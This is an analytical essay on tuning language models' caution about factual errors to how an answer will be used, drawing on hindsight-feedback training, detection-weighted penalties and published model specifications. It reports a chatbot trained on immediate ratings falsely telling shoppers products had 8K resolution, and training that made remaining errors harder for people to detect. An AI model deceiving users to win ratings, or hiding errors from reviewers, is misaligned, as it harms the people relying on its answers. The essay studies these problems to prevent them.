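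In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the person or model giving feedback sees an answer's consequences before rating it. In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers choosing among three products. Only the chatbot could see a table of each product's features.

1. A simulated customer with a particular requirement asked the chatbot for advice and either bought a product or left.
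2. A simulator revealed the outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution.
3. The simulated customer compared two such experiences and chose the better one, and these choices became the training data.

A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customer and the outcomes. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons in each setting and also tried the method on restaurant recommendations and course advice.

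In the shopping setting, training on immediate feedback made customers more satisfied but made their purchases worse. In one example, the chatbot trained this way falsely told a customer that two of the products had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return it. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable one, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

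| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer looking only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The third row shows that people using the conventionally trained chatbot would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reflect the harm a false statement does, at least when customers can't check the statement themselves.

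Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests unrelated to shopping, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be entirely accurate. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator can work out the outcome without access to the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot can't raise its score by making the outcome sound better. But this separation protects only against errors that the chatbot could exploit. If the simulator assumed that nobody ever publishes a biography, training would still make the model too bold for the directory page.

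The shopping simulator's task was also easy because a table showed whether a television had 8K resolution, whereas no table lists what happens after a company posts a biography. Rare but serious consequences are especially easy to miss. In the invented figures, only ten of the page's 2,000 readers acted on the accusation, so a simulator that followed one random reader at a time would show no action in 199 of 200 runs. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long, complex chains of cause and effect.

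Hindsight also doesn't show how the answer to a particular request will be used, so the simulator has to invent a use. Because the feedback still consists of comparisons, it doesn't record how bad an outcome was.

### Why real consequences are hard to use

Scoring an answer by its real consequences would avoid the simulator's mistakes. Band and colleagues also considered this, but concluded that it would be difficult to trace what a user learned from a text to a later decision and then feed the result back to the model.

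Training on consequences is difficult partly because they can take a long time to appear. A recruiter may not read the sister's biography for a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that wrote it. The developer would also have to track who read the page, which would invade those readers' privacy.

Even if the developer learned that the recruiter had rejected the sister, the cause would be unclear. The biography might contain 20 claims, and the recruiter might have rejected her for her salary demands. Training could lower the score of the whole biography, but that would penalize the true sentences too. Over millions of answers this noise might average out, but serious harm from any one kind of false sentence is probably too rare for that. The cancellation of Ashley MacIsaac's concert was unusual because the organizer could point to a particular false statement.

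User feedback is easier to collect, but it mostly reflects the user's interests. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, utility depended only on whether the shopper got a suitable product at a good price. A chatbot could have received the highest utility score even if it steered shoppers to the right television by inventing a scandal about another manufacturer. The directory company might be delighted with a detailed biography and never hear from the recruiter. The sister isn't a user, so she can't rate the answer, and a developer who treats missing feedback as success would count her loss as zero.

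### Penalizing errors that people miss

If developers reward models for pleasing people who can't check the answers, the errors that remain may be the ones people don't notice. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, tested this with models that describe images and answer questions about them. They then tried penalizing errors more heavily when people would find them harder to detect.

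Sixty-five volunteers first judged whether statements matched images. Five people judged each statement, each within 20 seconds. For a photograph of a boat, four of the five recognized that it was wrong to call the sky cloudless, but only one recognized that it was wrong to call the boat wooden.

These figures set the penalties. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses

k × (1 − share of people who judged the statement correctly)

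The penalty for an error about the boat's material is therefore four times the penalty for one about the sky. The training program raises k when the model makes too many errors that are hard to detect and lowers it when the model makes few. The developer sets the acceptable level of these errors, so this method also partly involves setting the penalty in advance.

Across three models, the extra penalty raised accuracy on the hard-to-check questions by 6 to 10 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning, and overall accuracy also rose slightly. For one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the researchers collected 100 false statements from each version's image descriptions. Ten people then judged the statements without knowing which version had produced them.

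| | Wrong answers on the test questions | False statements that people detected | Average time to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.3% | 70.0% | 12.39 seconds |
| Ordinary training | 22.7% | 60.0% | 13.15 seconds |
| Training with the extra penalty | 21.0% | 77.2% | 11.84 seconds |

Ordinary training made the model more accurate but made its remaining errors harder to catch, though it may still have been worthwhile. Multiplying the share of wrong answers by the share of false statements that people missed gives about 12% before training, 9% after ordinary training and 5% with the extra penalty. This is a rough illustration, because the two shares come from different tasks.

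The fall in detection after ordinary training is worrying, but ten people and one model are a small basis for a general conclusion. The differences in time are also slight. To get enough errors to study, the researchers told the model to make bold guesses about unclear details, so its mistakes may differ from those it would make in normal use.

The method accounts for the chance that someone catches an error in time, which most scores leave out, but not for how much damage an uncaught error does. For example, it heavily penalizes calling a fiberglass boat wooden because people miss the error, though hardly anyone would be worse off for believing it.

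Detection also depends on who is reading and what they can check. The volunteers had the image in front of them, but a stranger reading the sister's biography would have to call her former employer to check it. Her brother would spot the false accusation at once, so a penalty based on his judgment would be zero, while one based on strangers' judgments would be close to the maximum.

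## What to do when the use of an answer is unknown

The error penalty L can be set to suit the use of an answer only if someone knows the use, and often nobody does. The brother and the directory company send the same request, and neither has to explain why. Even the sender may not know yet, since the brother could laugh at the biography today and paste it into a public web page next year. The model still has to decide now whether to include the sentence about falsified accounts.

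A developer could hold every answer to one standard, or have the model give whatever answer works best across all the people who might be asking. The developer could also rely on businesses and users to say how the answer will be used, or have the model try to find out.

### One standard everywhere

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue in detail for judging AI systems by what they state, regardless of the effects. They considered a rule against *damaging* falsehoods, but enforcing it would require tracing events well beyond the statement, which is difficult and expensive. The rule would also miss cases where people never realized they had been deceived. If a board member quietly votes against the sister because of the false claim, an investigator may never find the harm, but could still establish that the sister didn't falsify any accounts.

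*Truthful AI* proposes a rule against *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the time should have been able to recognize this. A model doesn't break the rule by repeating a false claim that all the available evidence supported. Whether a statement breaks the rule also doesn't depend on why the model made it or how any particular listener reacts.

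Evans and colleagues considered requiring only honesty, meaning that a system states nothing it doesn't believe. But it is hard to establish what a system believes, or whether it has beliefs at all. And if training rewards both honesty and stating a convenient falsehood, the system could earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

They also argue that people who can't tell an AI system's true statements from its false ones may protect themselves by disbelieving both, which wastes the true ones. This argument supports a common standard especially for text that gets copied from one place to another. A recruiter who finds the sister's biography on a third website, for example, can't see whether the model wrote it under strict rules or loose ones.

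The best argument for uniformity, in my reading of the problem's structure, comes from their warning about personalized conversation.

A system that talks to each person separately could tell falsehoods only to the people who know least about a subject, so nobody who could spot the falsehoods would see them. A model that adjusts to its reader could start doing this without anyone intending it. If the model is held to the same standard for every reader, an auditor can ask the same question while posing as different kinds of reader and treat any difference in the answers as a fault.

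These are good reasons for a single standard of truth, but the error penalty can still vary. Evans and colleagues themselves write that the acceptable likelihood of falsity should probably vary with the context, and that users may want a different standard for legal information than for television recommendations. Courts already apply different standards of proof to the same question. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict a bookkeeper of theft, while a civil court can order repayment if the theft is more likely than not. Whether the sister falsified accounts doesn't depend on who asks, and neither does the probability that the evidence supports, so only the confidence threshold has to change.

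Evans and colleagues also want penalties to rise sharply with the severity of a falsehood, but they measure severity by how obviously far a statement is from the truth, not by how much harm it does. An elevator capacity limit that is 10% too high is close to the truth but could kill someone. A claim that the sister once worked as a trapeze artist could be far from the truth and hurt nobody. Distance from the truth is easier for a regulator to judge than harm, but a developer who used it to set L would set L too low for the elevator error.

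Their treatment of uncertainty raises a similar problem. They would let a model even suggest that the Earth is flat, as long as it did so tentatively and added that almost every scientist disagrees. This works for public questions, where a reader can easily check what scientists think. It works less well for a tentative accusation against an obscure administrator, which could damage her almost as much as a confident one.

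Evans and colleagues suggest that people who need more certainty than the common standard provides ask follow-up questions, a procedure they call truthfulness amplification. A user might ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind, or whether the statement would pass a stricter test. A board member could do this before voting. But the procedure only works for someone in a conversation with the system, as Evans and colleagues point out, so the directory's readers and the sister can't use it.

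### Choosing for everyone who might have asked

When people send identical requests and the model knows nothing else about them, its answer is in effect a policy for all of them. Anthropic takes this view in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask how best to respond to them overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, would use the answer to hurt people. Claude can answer others even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit is large.

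The constitution's factors for weighing harm include how likely and severe it is, whether it is reversible, and how many people it affects. Claude should also consider whether the people at risk have consented, how much its help adds to what is freely available, and whether it would contribute to the harm directly or only distantly.

Anthropic wrote this guidance mainly for requests that someone might misuse, but most of it also fits factual errors. For example, a cook who tries an unchecked recipe has consented to the risk, but the sister never agreed to anything. Two of the factors need more care. A model adds little to a wrongdoer's abilities by giving information that anyone can look up, but it is the only source of an accusation it invents. A model is also normally less responsible for harm that depends on someone else's free choice. But the directory company chooses to post the biography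 believing that it is true, so its choice shouldn't excuse the model much.

To illustrate the policy view, suppose 1,000 people request the sister's biography, and a calibrated model assigns 90% probability to the claim about the accounts. Of these people, 900 are casual readers, 90 will publish the text and 10 are board members about to vote. The gains and losses per person are the invented figures used earlier.

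| Sender | Number | Gain if the claim is true | Loss if it is false | Expected total from stating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual reader | 900 | 26 | 26 | 18,720 |
| Publisher | 90 | 370 | 7,000 | −33,030 |
| Board member | 10 | 100 | 8,041 | −7,141 |
| All | 1,000 | | | −21,451 |

Leaving the claim out scores 0, so the model should leave it out, even though stating it would be better for nine out of ten senders. The model would need to be about 93% sure of the claim before stating it to everyone.

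This is stricter than the earlier calculation, which gave every right answer 1 point, whoever received it. Here a publisher counts for far more than a casual reader, because more is at stake when an answer is published. If everyone who sent the question were either a casual reader or a publisher, the model should withhold the claim once just over 5% of them were publishers, compared with about 44% before. A developer would often have to guess whether the true share was 3% or 10%, because people publish the text outside the chat, where the developer can't see it.

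The model can also leave the claim out of the biography and mention it in a separate note, marked as unconfirmed. Suppose casual readers and board members respond to the note as they would to the claim, while publishers post only the biography. The expected total is then 18,720 − 7,141, or 11,579. The note is still better than silence unless more than about 35% of publishers post it too. It doesn't help the sister if a board member reads it and doesn't check the claim, but a clear warning might prompt some board members to call her former employer.

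### Letting the business or the user describe the use

A policy based on guesses about who is asking is less useful when someone can tell the model what the answer is for. The business that builds a product usually knows where the product's text will go, and it has a reason to care about errors if courts hold it responsible for them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's formal framework for model behavior (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), sets out how much say businesses and users have. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the levels of authority, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. No one can override a root-level rule in a conversation. The developer here is the business building on the model, so a directory company could require strict checking and its users couldn't switch it off.

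The December 2025 version of the Spec ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This improves on tests that give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, because it implies that L is greater than 0. But L could still be any positive number, so the ranking is consistent with a model that answers whenever it is more than 1% sure and with one that waits until it is 99% sure. In 2025 the Spec also called for more caution where small errors could have serious consequences, which is the right direction, but it did not specify how much more.

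OpenAI reorganized the Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A request with no stated use is often one of these. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about their uncertainty, account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and attend to the circumstances of those affected. The last two principles could protect the sister, who is neither the business nor the user, but they don't set a penalty for errors. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

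KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new version of the Spec is more concrete about privacy. It describes the principle of contextual integrity, under which information that suits a private reply may not belong in an email or a document. In the Spec's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. By the same reasoning, a model could mention a doubtful claim in a private reply and leave it out of a draft for publication, though the principle as KIberblick describes it covers private information rather than accuracy.

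The weakness of relying on the business is that an error may harm someone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that users can explicitly override user-level principles, and that OpenAI has moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level. A rule meant to protect outsiders like the sister would need to be set at a level that the people who might want to switch it off can't override.

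One solution is to make it easier to raise the threshold than to lower it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should similarly be warier of instructions that unlock unusual behavior than of instructions to be more careful. A company that falsely describes a private draft as public mostly deprives itself of some useful claims, but if it falsely describes a public page as private, the sister bears the risk. A model could therefore accept any request for more caution, but keep a minimum threshold for serious accusations against identifiable people, whatever the stated use. The brother would lose a few true claims under this rule, which seems reasonable.

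### Asking, assuming and reading the clues

If nobody has said how an answer will be used, the model can ask. KIberblick reports that, under the new Spec, a model should state its assumption or ask a question when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The bill example seems open to this criticism, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, while a request for a biography gives no such warning.

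The worked example gives a rough value for asking senders how they will use the answer. If they all answered truthfully, the model could state the claim to the casual readers alone and gain 18,720 units, or about 19 per request. Asking would beat silence if the interruption did less harm than that to each sender. But using the separate note gains 11,579 units without a question, so asking beats the note only if the harm is less than about 7 units per sender. Asking may be worthwhile for an accusation of fraud, but a user who had to answer a question about every doubtful date would soon stop using the product. Asking also fails when a program sends the request, or when the sender later changes their mind.

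Another option is to assume the worst, as the new Spec does for actions. Mowshowitz quotes its root-level rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows why such a rule is sensible. The rule usually does little harm, since an agent that behaves carefully in a simulation loses only some time. Assuming that someone will publish every answer does more harm, because the 900 casual readers would all lose a claim that was probably true.

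The model could instead infer the use from clues such as "this is for a news article". Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that models respond to such clues. They had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task specified. The models could reason about the task before choosing.

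In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has better "vibes", and two were objective, namely which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether choices differed between each pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 40% of these tests for subjective traits and 31% for objective ones. The changes were smaller for objective traits, where the gap in average rank between richer and poorer countries moved by 0.4 places, compared with 1.9 for subjective traits.

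On the two objective traits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made significantly different choices in 14 of the 20 tests, and Qwen3 in only one. Some of these shifts may involve countries with nearly equal figures, where a small influence is enough to change the choice, but a country's life expectancy is the same in a news article and a video script.

Trhlik and colleagues measured which option the models chose, not whether they checked more facts or expressed more doubt when writing for the public. Their results therefore show that a clue about where an answer will be used can affect the answer, but not that it makes a model more careful. A developer who wanted to rely on the sentence "I will publish this" to make a model more careful would have to test whether it does, for example by counting the unsupported claims in biographies written with and without the sentence.

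### Changing the caution without changing the facts

Details about the person asking can also wrongly affect an answer. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who's Asking?* that a model may adapt its wording and complexity to the user but should keep the factual content the same. To test whether models do this, they placed short self-descriptions before questions with a single right answer. One question was where Jürgen Aschoff, a pioneer in the study of biological rhythms, studied medicine. The self-descriptions included an aspiring shipbroker, a historian who insists on primary sources and a casual Wikipedia reader who accepts biographical information without checking it.

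The researchers took up to 1,000 questions from each of five datasets and kept only those that two separate classifiers labeled objective. They tested six models, all now old, and found that irrelevant details about the user could make factual answers less reliable. Some failures remained even with a basic remedy.

A model has good reason to be more careful with a casual reader, because someone who doesn't check an answer is more likely to be misled. If a model assigns a 70% probability to one university being the one Aschoff attended, it could name that university to a historian who will look it up, and tell a casual reader that the answer is uncertain. It should never give the two readers different universities.

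This suggests a test for any model that adapts its answers to how they will be used. Given the same evidence, the model should assign a claim the same probability in every context, and a stricter context should only remove claims or add doubt. The model should therefore be willing to make any claim about the sister in the private chat that it would put on the directory page. If the two versions contradict each other, the model fails the test. An auditor could check this by comparing the texts, which would meet much of Evans and colleagues' concern about systems that tell different people different things.

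The test also rules out reporting that the sister resigned when the model estimates that her employer probably dismissed her for fraud, although a pure calculation of expected harm can favor that report. The model should instead leave out the reason for her departure. When withholding an answer is dangerous, as with an urgent medical problem, the model should give its best answer and indicate how uncertain that answer is.

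Two versions of an answer can legitimately differ if the model has done more research for one of them. Before writing for the directory, it might search court records and discover that the fraud case concerned another administrator with the same name. The public page would then be right, while the brother's earlier chat was wrong. The harm an error could cause can justify the extra search, but once the model has found the court record, it should give the brother the corrected answer too.
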